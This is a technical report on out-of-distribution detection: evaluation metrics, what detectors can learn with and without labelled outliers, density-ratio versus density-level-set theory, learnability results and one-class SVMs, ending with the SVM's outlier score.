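# Out-of-distribution detectors learned with and without labelled outliers

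## The detection problem and the data a detector learns from

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that scores how much an input differs from the data used to train a machine-learning system. Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats by breed. Given a photograph of a truck, it still names a breed, perhaps with high confidence, because it can only answer with breeds. A detector can reject the photograph before it reaches the network. Banks use the same kind of tool to find fraudulent card payments, and engineers use it to find intruders on computer networks and failing parts in machines.

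In-distribution data, also called "normal data" or "inliers", are examples from the distribution that the system is meant for. Here, "outlier", "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution input" all mean an input from any other distribution. Some researchers distinguish between these terms. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain the difference with cats: a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the same methods look for all three by finding points where normal data are sparse. The distinction still explains a common error. A detector that looks for sparse regions will tend to flag a LaPerm because it is rare, even though it is a valid input for a cat classifier.

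Someone also has to decide which inputs count as outside the distribution. A dog belongs to a new class, while a cat photographed in fog belongs to an old class under changed conditions. *ClusterMine* (2025), which presents a detector built on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and text, argues that an ideal detector reacts to new classes and ignores changed conditions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that changed conditions matter too, because some make the task impossible even though the classes are the same, and medical scans often contain artefacts that no training set covers. The second view is probably more useful to a builder, who can test the system under changed conditions and treat the inputs it gets wrong as outliers.

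### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each input $x$ an outlier score $s(x)$, and a higher score means more outlying. The detector flags every input with $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. The ten inputs below are an invented example for the cat classifier.

| Input | Truth | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | outlier | 0.95 |
| LaPerm cat | in-distribution | 0.90 |
| Page of text | outlier | 0.80 |
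| Rabbit | outlier | 0.70 |
| Blurred cat | in-distribution | 0.60 |
| Cat in a costume | in-distribution | 0.50 |
| Small dog with cat-like fur | outlier | 0.40 |
| Tabby cat | in-distribution | 0.30 |
| Siamese cat | in-distribution | 0.20 |
| Persian cat | in-distribution | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.55 the detector flags the first five inputs, of which three are outliers. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Recall is the share of outliers that it flags, 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, 3 of 5, or 60%. In symbols:

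$$\text{FPR} = P(s(x) > \tau \mid \text{inlier}), \quad \text{recall} = P(s(x) > \tau \mid \text{outlier}), \quad \text{precision} = P(\text{outlier} \mid s(x) > \tau)$$

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the dog and raises recall to 100%, but it also flags the costumed cat, which raises the false positive rate to 50%. A builder can estimate the false positive rate from in-distribution data alone but needs outliers to estimate recall, and that estimate holds only for outliers like the ones in the test.

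Two measures of the ranking don't require a fixed threshold. One is AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier (*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, 2025). In the table, the outlier scores higher in 19 of the 4 × 6 = 24 outlier-inlier pairs, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for an uninformative one.

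AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each outlier. In the table, those values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, which average to 0.75.

AUROC and AUPR behave differently when outliers are rare. If the test set holds ten copies of each cat but the same four outliers, recall, false positive rate and AUROC don't change. Precision at the threshold of 0.55 falls from 60% to 13%, because the detector now flags 20 cats along with 3 outliers, and AUPR falls from 0.75 to 0.38. Random scores would give an AUPR roughly equal to the share of outliers in the test set, so this chance level also falls, from 0.40 to 0.06. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, has a chance level of about 0.67 on its raw data and 0.5 on a balanced version. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless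 the share of outliers is reported with it.

Many papers advise preferring AUPR when outliers are rare, on the ground that AUROC is then too optimistic; *What Information Matters?* (2026) is a recent example. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this is wrong as a general rule. If $t$ is the score of a randomly drawn outlier, then

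$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - P(\text{inlier})\; \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s(x) > t)}\right]$$

The denominator is the share of all inputs that score above $t$. It is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there lower AUPR more, while AUROC weights all false positives equally. In the original ten inputs, swapping the scores of the LaPerm and the page of text corrects one error and raises AUROC to 0.83. Swapping the scores of the costumed cat and the small dog instead has the same effect on AUROC. AUPR rises to 0.83 with the first swap but only to 0.77 with the second.

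The choice between AUROC and AUPR therefore depends on which errors matter. AUPR suits an analyst who has time for only the top few alarms, because it emphasizes the top of the list. If missing an outlier is the more serious mistake, the low-scoring dog deserves at least as much attention as the LaPerm. The common advice is right about workload, since AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms come with each outlier caught. Precision at the chosen threshold, computed for the share of outliers the builder expects in use, measures this more directly than either area.

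Another measure, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" or FPR95, has two incompatible meanings. *MorphSNN* (2026) treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of inliers flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats inliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of inliers. The table has so few inputs that reaching 95% means catching every outlier under the first convention and accepting every inlier under the second. For the same detector, the first gives 50% and the second 75%. Below, outliers are the positive class.

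### Why outliers do not form an ordinary class

A classifier can learn what a cat looks like because cats resemble one another. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff et al., 2019), which introduced the Deep SAD method, points out that this similarity holds for in-distribution data but not for outliers. Anything that is not a cat counts as an outlier, so a truck and a page of text get the same label even though they have nothing else in common. Training on more trucks would therefore do little to help a classifier recognise a rabbit as an outlier.

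The outliers in a collection may also differ from those that arrive later. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) give several reasons in *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey. New types arise that have no labels yet. Fraudsters and intruders change their behaviour to look normal. In air traffic safety, an outlier can mean a catastrophe, so there are very few to collect. The outliers in a training set are mostly ones that have already happened and that somebody noticed.

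*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) used coloured handwritten digits, with all red digits and all ones, whatever their colour, as the in-distribution data. A classifier trained with only blue outliers reached an AUROC of 75% over all types of outlier, compared with 98% for one trained on auxiliary outliers, which are real data from another source that stand in for outliers. Colour alone largely separates the training examples in this dataset, so a classifier can easily learn a rule that misses other outliers.

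Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found something similar in less artificial data on the misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. They compared a detector trained only on normal data with one also trained on a single type of misuse. Adding the misuse data raised recall on that type and a similar one from almost zero to above 93%, but lowered it by over 50% on two dissimilar types. Training on labelled outliers can therefore make a detector worse at finding other outliers, though the losses were small or absent in other pairings that Ye and colleagues tried.

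The alternative is to describe the in-distribution data alone and treat whatever falls outside the description as an outlier. Minter proposed such a method, a "single-class classifier", in 1975 to pick out one crop, such as wheat, in multispectral data without labels for the other crops. Moya was writing about one-class classification by 1989, in *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*, although the name is usually traced to *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, a 1993 paper by Moya, Koch and Hostetler on recognising targets in radar images. They blamed the failure of many ordinary networks on the networks' "open decision boundaries". A one-class method needs a boundary that encloses the data, because a straight line between tanks and trucks, for instance, leaves an unlimited region on the tank side, where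 anything counts as a tank however little it looks like one.

### The data a builder may have

Some builders have only clean in-distribution data. Medicine comes close to this, since Chandola and colleagues observe that its labelled records typically belong to healthy patients. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) think that many applications can easily supply truly clean data, whereas Ruff and colleagues call such data rather rare. The two surveys may have different data in mind, since a year of machine logs takes much longer to check than a folder of cat photographs, which takes an afternoon.

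Logs like that are likely to suffer from contamination, meaning outliers in the training data that nobody has noticed. A machine may have started to wear out while engineers were still recording its "normal" behaviour. Ruff and colleagues write the resulting distribution as a mixture,

$$P = (1 - \eta)\,P^{+} + \eta\,P^{-}$$

where $P^{+}$ is the in-distribution data, $P^{-}$ the outliers and $\eta$ the contamination rate. At a rate of 1%, a set of 50,000 records contains about 500 outliers, and a detector that takes all 50,000 as normal will stretch its boundary to include them. A tighter boundary can shut them out again, usually at the price of more false alarms.

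In a third situation, the builder has a large set of mostly in-distribution data and a few labelled outliers. The labels come from experts who have checked a sample or from staff who have investigated past alarms. They can be expensive if a pathologist or an aerospace engineer has to supply them, but even a handful may be worth having. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, cites 2021 work by Fort and others in which a few outlier examples improved detection when the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained network.

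Credit card companies hold labelled records of past fraud, so they have many outliers, probably of several types. Ruff and colleagues note that if those examples represented all future outliers, the task would be ordinary two-class classification. They consider this fully labelled setting the least common in practice. Recording each outlier's type as well as its label is useful because the builder can then leave one type out of training and test whether the detector still finds it.

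The last source is the unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers that the system receives in deployment. Only this data is certain to come from the conditions the detector will face, including any change in the inliers themselves, such as from a new camera. But the share of outliers in it is unknown. Chandola and colleagues warn that methods which learn directly from such a mixture assume that inliers are far more frequent than outliers, and produce many more false alarms if this is untrue. A builder who also has verified inliers can compare them with the mixture. The literature calls this learning from positive and unlabelled examples, where "positive" means in-distribution.

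These situations overlap. A factory might have contaminated logs, six documented breakdowns and a live stream of sensor readings. When there are no real outliers, builders sometimes train the detector on auxiliary outliers or on artificial points, called synthetic outliers.

### What "semi-supervised" means

Papers use the names for these settings inconsistently. In the survey by Chandola and colleagues, a semi-supervised method trains on examples labelled as normal and on no outliers. Ye and colleagues adopt that usage and call a method "supervised" if it sees any labelled outliers, so they class Deep SAD as supervised. In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, "semi-supervised" describes methods that use some labelled outliers alongside mostly normal unlabelled data, which includes Deep SAD. The later review by Ruff and colleagues calls the older usage confusing. Ye and colleagues also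 depart from it when they discuss their score distributions, where "semi-supervised training" refers to Deep SAD.

This report uses three terms to classify methods by their training data. A one-class method trains only on in-distribution data, though that data may be contaminated. A supervised method trains a classifier to separate in-distribution data from labelled outliers. A semi-supervised method models the in-distribution data and also uses some labelled outliers or unlabelled data. Papers may use these terms differently, so it is safer to check a paper's training data than to rely on the label in its title.

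### Representations

A detector usually works on a representation of the input rather than on raw pixels or characters. This representation is a list of numbers (a feature vector), often taken from one of the last layers of a neural network. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the reason with an image of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to an image of a dog than to images of other cats. Distances between raw images mostly reflect colour and background. A network that has learned to recognise objects can give the white cat a feature vector close to those of other cats, so even a simple measure of distance becomes informative.

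Learning such features from in-distribution data alone is hard, because photographs of cats don't show which differences between a cat and a dog matter. A network pre-trained on a large and varied collection has already been exposed to many of those differences, which is the main reason builders now train most image and text detectors on features from such a network. This also takes little compute, because the network processes each example only once and the detector trained on its features can be small enough to retrain in minutes. That detector can be a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the data, or an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild the data.

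Outlier scores computed directly from a classifier's softmax output (its list of class probabilities) need no separately trained detector. The best known is the negative of the highest class probability, so an input gets a high outlier score when the classifier gives no class a high probability.

The representation also affects which detector works best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares many scores on image classifiers. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for outliers close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features improved relative to them as the outliers became more distant. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer design, the best scores were mainly those that measure how badly a simplified model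 of the features reconstructs an input. The paper also discusses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of a class relative to that class's spread. This score did well on small image sets but seemed unreliable on the much larger ImageNet, until later work found that rescaling the features removed much of the problem. A detector may thus perform poorly because of its features, and trying a second representation is often an easy way to find out.

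## What can be learned with and without labelled outliers

A detector approximates how common an input is among inliers compared with outliers, whatever its data and features. A detector that computed this ratio exactly would be the best possible. Labelled outliers let a builder estimate the ratio, but with in-distribution data alone, a builder can estimate only how common an input is among inliers and has to assume how common it is among outliers.

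### The best possible detector

Let $p_{in}(x)$ and $p_{out}(x)$ be the densities of inliers and outliers at $x$, where a density is the amount of probability per unit of volume. If a detector flags a region $F$ of the input space, its false positive rate is the integral of $p_{in}$ over $F$ and its recall is the integral of $p_{out}$ over $F$. To find the best region, put a price $k$ on false positives and maximise

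$$\text{recall} - k \cdot \text{FPR} = \int_F \big(p_{out}(x) - k\,p_{in}(x)\big)\,dx$$

The integral is largest when $F$ contains exactly the points where the bracket is positive. The detector should therefore flag $x$ when

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)} < \frac{1}{k}$$

No other detector with the same false positive rate has a higher recall, because a detector that did would have made the integral larger. This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The constant depends on how many false alarms the builder will accept, but the ranking of inputs by $r$ does not. Ranking by $r$ therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC, as *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out. Even this detector makes errors wherever inliers and outliers overlap.

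If a miss is as bad as a false alarm and a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are outliers, the constant is $\pi/(1-\pi)$. With 1% outliers, the detector should flag an input only if its density among outliers is more than 99 times its density among inliers.

A classifier trained on both kinds of data estimates $r$ without estimating either density. Suppose that a share $w$ of the training examples are inliers, and let $c(x)$ be the true probability that a training example at $x$ is an inlier. Bayes' rule gives

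$$c(x) = \frac{w\,p_{in}(x)}{w\,p_{in}(x) + (1-w)\,p_{out}(x)}, \quad \text{so} \quad r(x) = \frac{1-w}{w} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

*A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) gives this formula for classes of unequal size. With 50,000 inliers and 500 labelled outliers, the first factor is 500/50,000 = 0.01. If the classifier gives an input a 90% probability of being an inlier, then $r$ is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the density at that input is about eleven times as high among outliers as among inliers. A detector that flags only inputs below 50% would not flag it. The imbalance multiplies every ratio by the same constant, so it doesn't change how inputs are ranked, and a different threshold corrects for it.

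This works only if the classifier's output approximates the true probability. Training with a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy ensures this in principle, because the true probability minimises the expected loss. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) shows that the choice among these losses still matters, because each penalises errors in the ratio differently. A larger problem with finite data is that the classifier learns $r$ only where it has training examples and extrapolates everywhere else.

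### Density level sets

Without labelled outliers, we can't estimate $p_{out}$. One-class methods in effect treat it as a constant, so the rule becomes "flag $x$ when $p_{in}(x)$ is below some level $\lambda$". The region they accept, $\{x : p_{in}(x) > \lambda\}$, is called a density level set. Ruff and colleagues equivalently describe it as the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the inliers. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the smallest region that holds 95% of the data runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Estimating the whole density needs more data than any other way of finding such a region, and some one-class methods estimate a single boundary instead.

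*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows that a level set is optimal if outliers are spread evenly over the region where inliers occur. A level set can do arbitrarily badly if the outliers are spread very unevenly and overlap substantially with the inliers. How outliers are distributed elsewhere matters little, because those that land where inliers almost never occur are easy to catch.

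Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made the assumption explicit and showed that finding a level set is itself a classification problem. They start with a reference distribution $\mu$, which the builder chooses, and let $h(x)$ be the density of the inliers relative to $\mu$. An input counts as an outlier when $h(x) \le \rho$. Now imagine a training set in which a share $1/(1+\rho)$ of the examples are inliers and the rest are random draws from $\mu$. By Bayes' rule,

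$$P(\text{inlier} \mid x) = \frac{h(x)}{h(x) + \rho}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$. The best classifier for the artificial task therefore accepts the level set and rejects everything else, except possibly on a set of $\mu$-probability zero.

Suppose the inliers follow N(0,1) and $\mu$ is uniform from −10 to 10, with density 0.05. At ±1.96 the inlier density is 0.058, so $h$ is about 1.17. A good classifier trained on 1,000 inliers and 1,170 uniform points, with a 50% probability threshold, should recover roughly the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Adding more uniform points would shrink the interval.

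Steinwart and colleagues also prove that the equivalence survives imperfect training. As a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible, the region it accepts approaches the level set, and the reverse holds too. This gives builders a way to compare one-class detectors without any outliers. Nobody can measure directly how far a detector's region is from the true level set, because the true one is unknown. But the error rate on the artificial task is

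$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,\text{FPR} + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\mu(\text{accepted region})$$

and held-out inliers plus draws from $\mu$ are enough to estimate it. The comparison is only as good as $\mu$. Steinwart and colleagues stress that $\mu$ and $\rho$ together define what an outlier is, and that many popular density methods set $\mu$ to uniform without mentioning it. Their result also justifies training on synthetic outliers, provided that the builder chooses their distribution and number to match.

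### Why the representation changes the answer

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the scale used. Suppose that the logarithms of a customer's card payments follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the median payment is £50. On the logarithmic scale, the density at £150 is almost eight times the density at £5, so the £5 payment looks more unusual. In pounds, the density at £5 is almost four times the density at £150, so the £150 payment looks more unusual. The order reverses because the logarithm stretches the range of small amounts and squeezes the range of large ones.

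For any smooth invertible change of representation $z = f(x)$, the density changes by the factor by which $f$ stretches space locally:

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, draw strong conclusions from this formula. One change of representation makes any strictly positive density on a convex space uniform, and then a density threshold can't tell any two inputs apart. Another can give every input almost any density the builder likes. They illustrate the problem with an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the rest are shades of black. Most people would pick out the white pixels. But the black shades fill a thousand times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so the two have equal densities, and a density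 threshold flags one particular dark grey instead.

The ratio $r(x)$ doesn't change under an invertible change of representation, because both densities change by the same factor, which cancels. With labelled outliers and unlimited data, any invertible representation would therefore give the same detector. Thresholding $p_{in}$ amounts to assuming that $p_{out}$ is uniform in the chosen features, so the choice of features also determines $p_{out}$. Pre-trained features help a one-class method when they place unfamiliar objects in regions where in-distribution data is sparse. If they don't, collecting more in-distribution data won't help.

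Neural networks that estimate image densities have failed badly as outlier detectors. When trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues blame poor estimates. They argue that even infinitely many samples from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would not include a house number, so a perfect model would give it a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical because adding even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible, and their own argument against relying on densities applies even to perfect models. Zhang and colleagues are probably right about house numbers, since their true density would still be tiny with so little noise. Le Lan and Dinh's objection matters more for outliers that resemble inliers.

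### One input, two verdicts

Let the inliers follow N(0,1) and the known outliers N(4,1), a normal distribution with the same spread and mean 4. The ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}$$

The table compares two detectors, each with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. The ratio detector flags everything above 1.64, where $r$ falls below about 4.1. The density detector flags everything more than 1.96 from zero.

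| $x$ | $p_{in}(x)$ | $p_{out}(x)$ | $r(x)$ | Ratio detector | Density detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00013 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | accepts | flags |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00013 | 2,981 | accepts | accepts |
| 1.8 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 2.2 | flags | accepts |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | flags | flags |

At −4, the density detector rejects the input because inliers are extremely rare there, but an ideal classifier accepts it with near certainty because known outliers are 26 billion times rarer. If every outlier really comes from N(4,1), the classifier is right and the density detector has raised a false alarm about an unusual inlier, like the LaPerm among the cats.

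The labels help little in this example. On outliers from N(4,1), the ratio detector has a recall of 99.1% and the density detector 97.9%. On a novel type from N(−4,1), the density detector still catches 97.9%, but the ratio detector catches almost none. Ye and colleagues measured a milder form of this trade-off in their data on misused mobile-phone frequencies.

The ratio rule is optimal for the $p_{out}$ it uses, so the error comes from $p_{out}$. Suppose the builder allows for unknown kinds of outliers by spreading 1% of $p_{out}$ uniformly from −10 to 10. At −4 this adds 0.0005 to $p_{out}$, and $r$ drops from 26 billion to 0.27, so the detector now flags the input. Its recall on N(4,1) hardly changes. Even this small allowance greatly changes $r$ where both original densities are tiny, which is most of the input space.

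Training alone won't build this allowance into a classifier. The logarithm of $r$ is $8 - 4x$, the kind of straight line that logistic regression fits. Of 50,000 inliers, only one or two would fall below −4, and no labelled outlier would. So the classifier's high confidence at −4 comes almost entirely from extending a line fitted between 0 and 4.

### Outliers among the inliers

Labels matter much more when outliers lie where inliers are dense. Suppose a healthy sensor gives readings from N(0,1), while a stuck sensor gives readings very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A density threshold rates the stuck readings as more normal than most healthy ones. Its AUROC is 0.06, far worse than guessing, and more in-distribution data would not raise it.

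The ratio detector flags readings close to zero. It reaches an AUROC of 0.94 and, at a false positive rate of 5%, catches 47% of the stuck readings. The rest are hard to distinguish from healthy ones using a single number. Fraudulent payments that imitate ordinary ones pose a similar problem, as may any outlier whose distinguishing feature the representation has discarded.

What a builder can hope to learn therefore depends on the data as follows.

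| Training data | What it lets a builder estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution data only | $p_{in}$ and the false positive rate | Outliers fall where $p_{in}$ is low in the chosen representation |
| In-distribution data and many labelled outliers | $r$ for the known types | Later outliers resemble the labelled ones |
| In-distribution data and a few labelled outliers | $p_{in}$, corrected near the labelled outliers | Novel types fall where $p_{in}$ is low |
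| In-distribution data and an unlabelled mixture | The ranking by $r$ for outliers in the mixture | Inliers in the mixture follow the same distribution as the verified ones |

Ruff and colleagues recommend basing detection mainly on density estimation, even when every example has a label. They describe supervised detection as "label-informed density level set estimation" because labelled outliers rarely represent everything that isn't normal. That advice is limited in cases like the stuck sensor, where the detector has to follow the labels over the density.

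Unlabelled data can also reveal outliers in dense regions, which is perhaps surprising. Blanchard and colleagues train a classifier to separate verified inliers from the unlabelled mixture. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture are outliers, then

$$\frac{p_{mix}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}$$

The left side rises whenever $p_{out}/p_{in}$ rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order and the optimal detectors are identical. The builder doesn't need to know $\pi$, only that it isn't zero. A single stuck reading looks healthy, but if 2% of readings come from stuck sensors, the mixture is 18% denser at zero than healthy readings alone, and a classifier with enough data can learn that difference.

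This method needs more data. In the bound that Blanchard and colleagues prove, errors on the artificial task are multiplied by $1/\pi$ on the real one, where $\pi$ is the share of outliers in the mixture. If that share is 2%, the factor is 50. The method also treats every difference between the two samples as a sign of outliers. If a new camera has changed the inliers since the builder verified them, the classifier will learn to flag images from the new camera. The mixture also provides no information about outlier types that are absent from it.

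### When in-distribution data is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any score computed from a single input there is some distribution of outliers on which the detector does no better than guessing, even if its builder knows the inlier density $p_{in}$ exactly. For example, if healthy readings follow N(0,1) and a fault deletes minus signs, the faulty readings have the same distribution of $p_{in}(x)$ as healthy ones, because the density is the same at x and −x. Scoring readings by density therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5. A detector trained on labelled examples of the fault could reach 0.75 by ranking positive readings above negative ones.

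Guarantees are therefore possible only for restricted families of outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked which restrictions are enough. They call a pairing of an inlier distribution and an outlier distribution, mixed in some proportion, a "domain". An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ inliers and no outliers, and picks a detector from a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all those that a given neural network can represent. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if some algorithm satisfies

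$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \quad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every domain $D$ in the collection. Here $R_D$ is the risk, meaning the expected loss on test inputs from $D$. In words, with enough inliers the algorithm must come close to the best detector in $\mathcal{H}$, whichever outliers turn up and however common they are.

Overlap between inliers and outliers is usually fatal to this. With N(0,1) and N(4,1), the detector with the fewest errors flags everything above 2 when half the inputs are outliers, and everything above 3.15 when 1% are. A sample of inliers contains no information about which case applies, so no single choice can be best in both. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition on the lowest achievable risk. As the share of outliers $\alpha$ varies, it must follow a straight line:

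$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{out}(h)$$

In the example, the right side is zero, because flagging nothing makes no errors on inliers and flagging everything makes none on outliers. The left side is 2.3% when $\alpha$ is one half. The condition fails, so detection isn't learnable even for this one pair of distributions. Yet the detector that flags everything above 2 catches 97.7% of the outliers with a false positive rate of 2.3%, which many builders would be happy with. "Not learnable" here means that no algorithm can guarantee the optimum, but a detector can still be useful.

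Ruling out overlap isn't sufficient either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping domains if $\mathcal{H}$ has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension, as ordinary neural networks do), can flag any given input, and contains detectors that accept arbitrarily many inputs. They then identify situations in which it is learnable:

- There are only finitely many possible inputs, inliers and outliers never overlap, and the set of detectors is rich enough. For fully connected networks on non-overlapping domains, finiteness is also necessary.
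- Only finitely many inlier distributions are possible, the inputs are bounded, and for each inlier distribution one detector is nearly optimal on the inliers and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. They call this "compatibility", and it is necessary as well as sufficient here.
- The average of the inlier and outlier densities stays between fixed positive limits over a region of finite size, $\mathcal{H}$ has limited capacity, and some detector in it makes no errors.
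- The outliers keep a minimum distance from the inliers in a closed and bounded space. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples then succeeds, given a learnable classifier for the inliers.

The finiteness condition has little bearing on a realistic training set. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 8 bits per channel are finite in number, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of them. Compatibility is more informative, because a builder needs one boundary that suits all the outliers. N(4,1) and N(−4,1) nearly allow this, with a cutoff on each side, whereas the stuck sensor needs a gap in the middle.

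In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of outliers and so doesn't require choosing a threshold for an unknown share. They still found impossibility results, both for all domains and, under some conditions, for non-overlapping ones. The ranking itself depends on the outliers, as the stuck sensor illustrates. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) extends the theory with necessary and sufficient conditions for transformers of fixed depth or width.

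The most direct answer to the 2022 paper is more optimistic. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that its definition requires one sample size that suffices for every domain in the collection. They call this "uniform" learnability. In the "non-uniform" version, the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy and stop, but the number of inliers it needs may depend on the distribution. Their main results, all for inliers and outliers that never overlap, are these:

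| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Outliers are more than a known distance $d$ from inliers | yes | if the inlier region has a known maximum size |
| $p_{in}$ or $p_{out}$ changes smoothly, within known limits | yes | if the inlier region has a known maximum size |
| The inlier region is convex (two or more dimensions) | no | no |
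| The inlier region is convex and the inliers have a density | yes | no |

The first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result because it puts no limit on the detector's capacity. Its proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists in a set that ordinary supervised learning can handle. The counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This set is about as simple as a set of detectors can be, but a learner cannot identify the excluded number from any finite sample of inliers.

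The smoothness row is the most interesting for outliers close to the inliers, a case that Fang and colleagues had left open. If $p_{out}$ can't rise abruptly, few outliers can lie very close to an inlier, so small balls around the training examples are safe to accept. If $p_{in}$ is smooth instead, the algorithm estimates it and accepts the regions where it is high enough. These regions again form a density level set.

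If the gap $d$ is known, the algorithm accepts every input within $d$ of a training example and flags the rest. This is a threshold on the distance to the nearest neighbour, and it never misses an outlier if the gap exists. But in-distribution data can't show whether the gap exists or how large it is. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have such a gap in the representation of a suitably trained network, which would help explain why detectors work better in practice than one might expect from the impossibility theorems. A builder can check for such a gap only with actual outliers, and only for the types of outlier they have.

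## Learning from in-distribution data with one-class SVMs and hyperspheres

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) estimates a density level set without estimating the density everywhere. It gives each training point a weight, adds up a new input's weighted similarities to those points, and flags the input if the total is too low. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) sets out the method and its theory.

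The similarity comes from a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ of two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-g\,\|x-y\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger $g$ makes the kernel narrower. A kernel is also an inner product $\langle \phi(x), \phi(y) \rangle$ of two vectors in a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions but which nobody has to compute. In that space, an input unlike any training point has an inner product of almost zero with all of them, just as the origin does. The one-class SVM therefore treats the origin as a stand-in for outliers and looks for the plane that separates the data from it by the widest margin:

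$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $n$ is the number of training points, $w$ gives the direction of the plane, $\rho$ is its offset, and $\xi_i$ measures how far point $i$ falls on the wrong side. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, determines the penalty for leaving points outside.

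Lagrange multipliers turn this into a problem about one weight $\alpha_i$ per training point. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi(x_i)$, that the weights sum to 1, and that none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$. This leaves the dual problem

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

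which contains only kernel values. The outlier score is

$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

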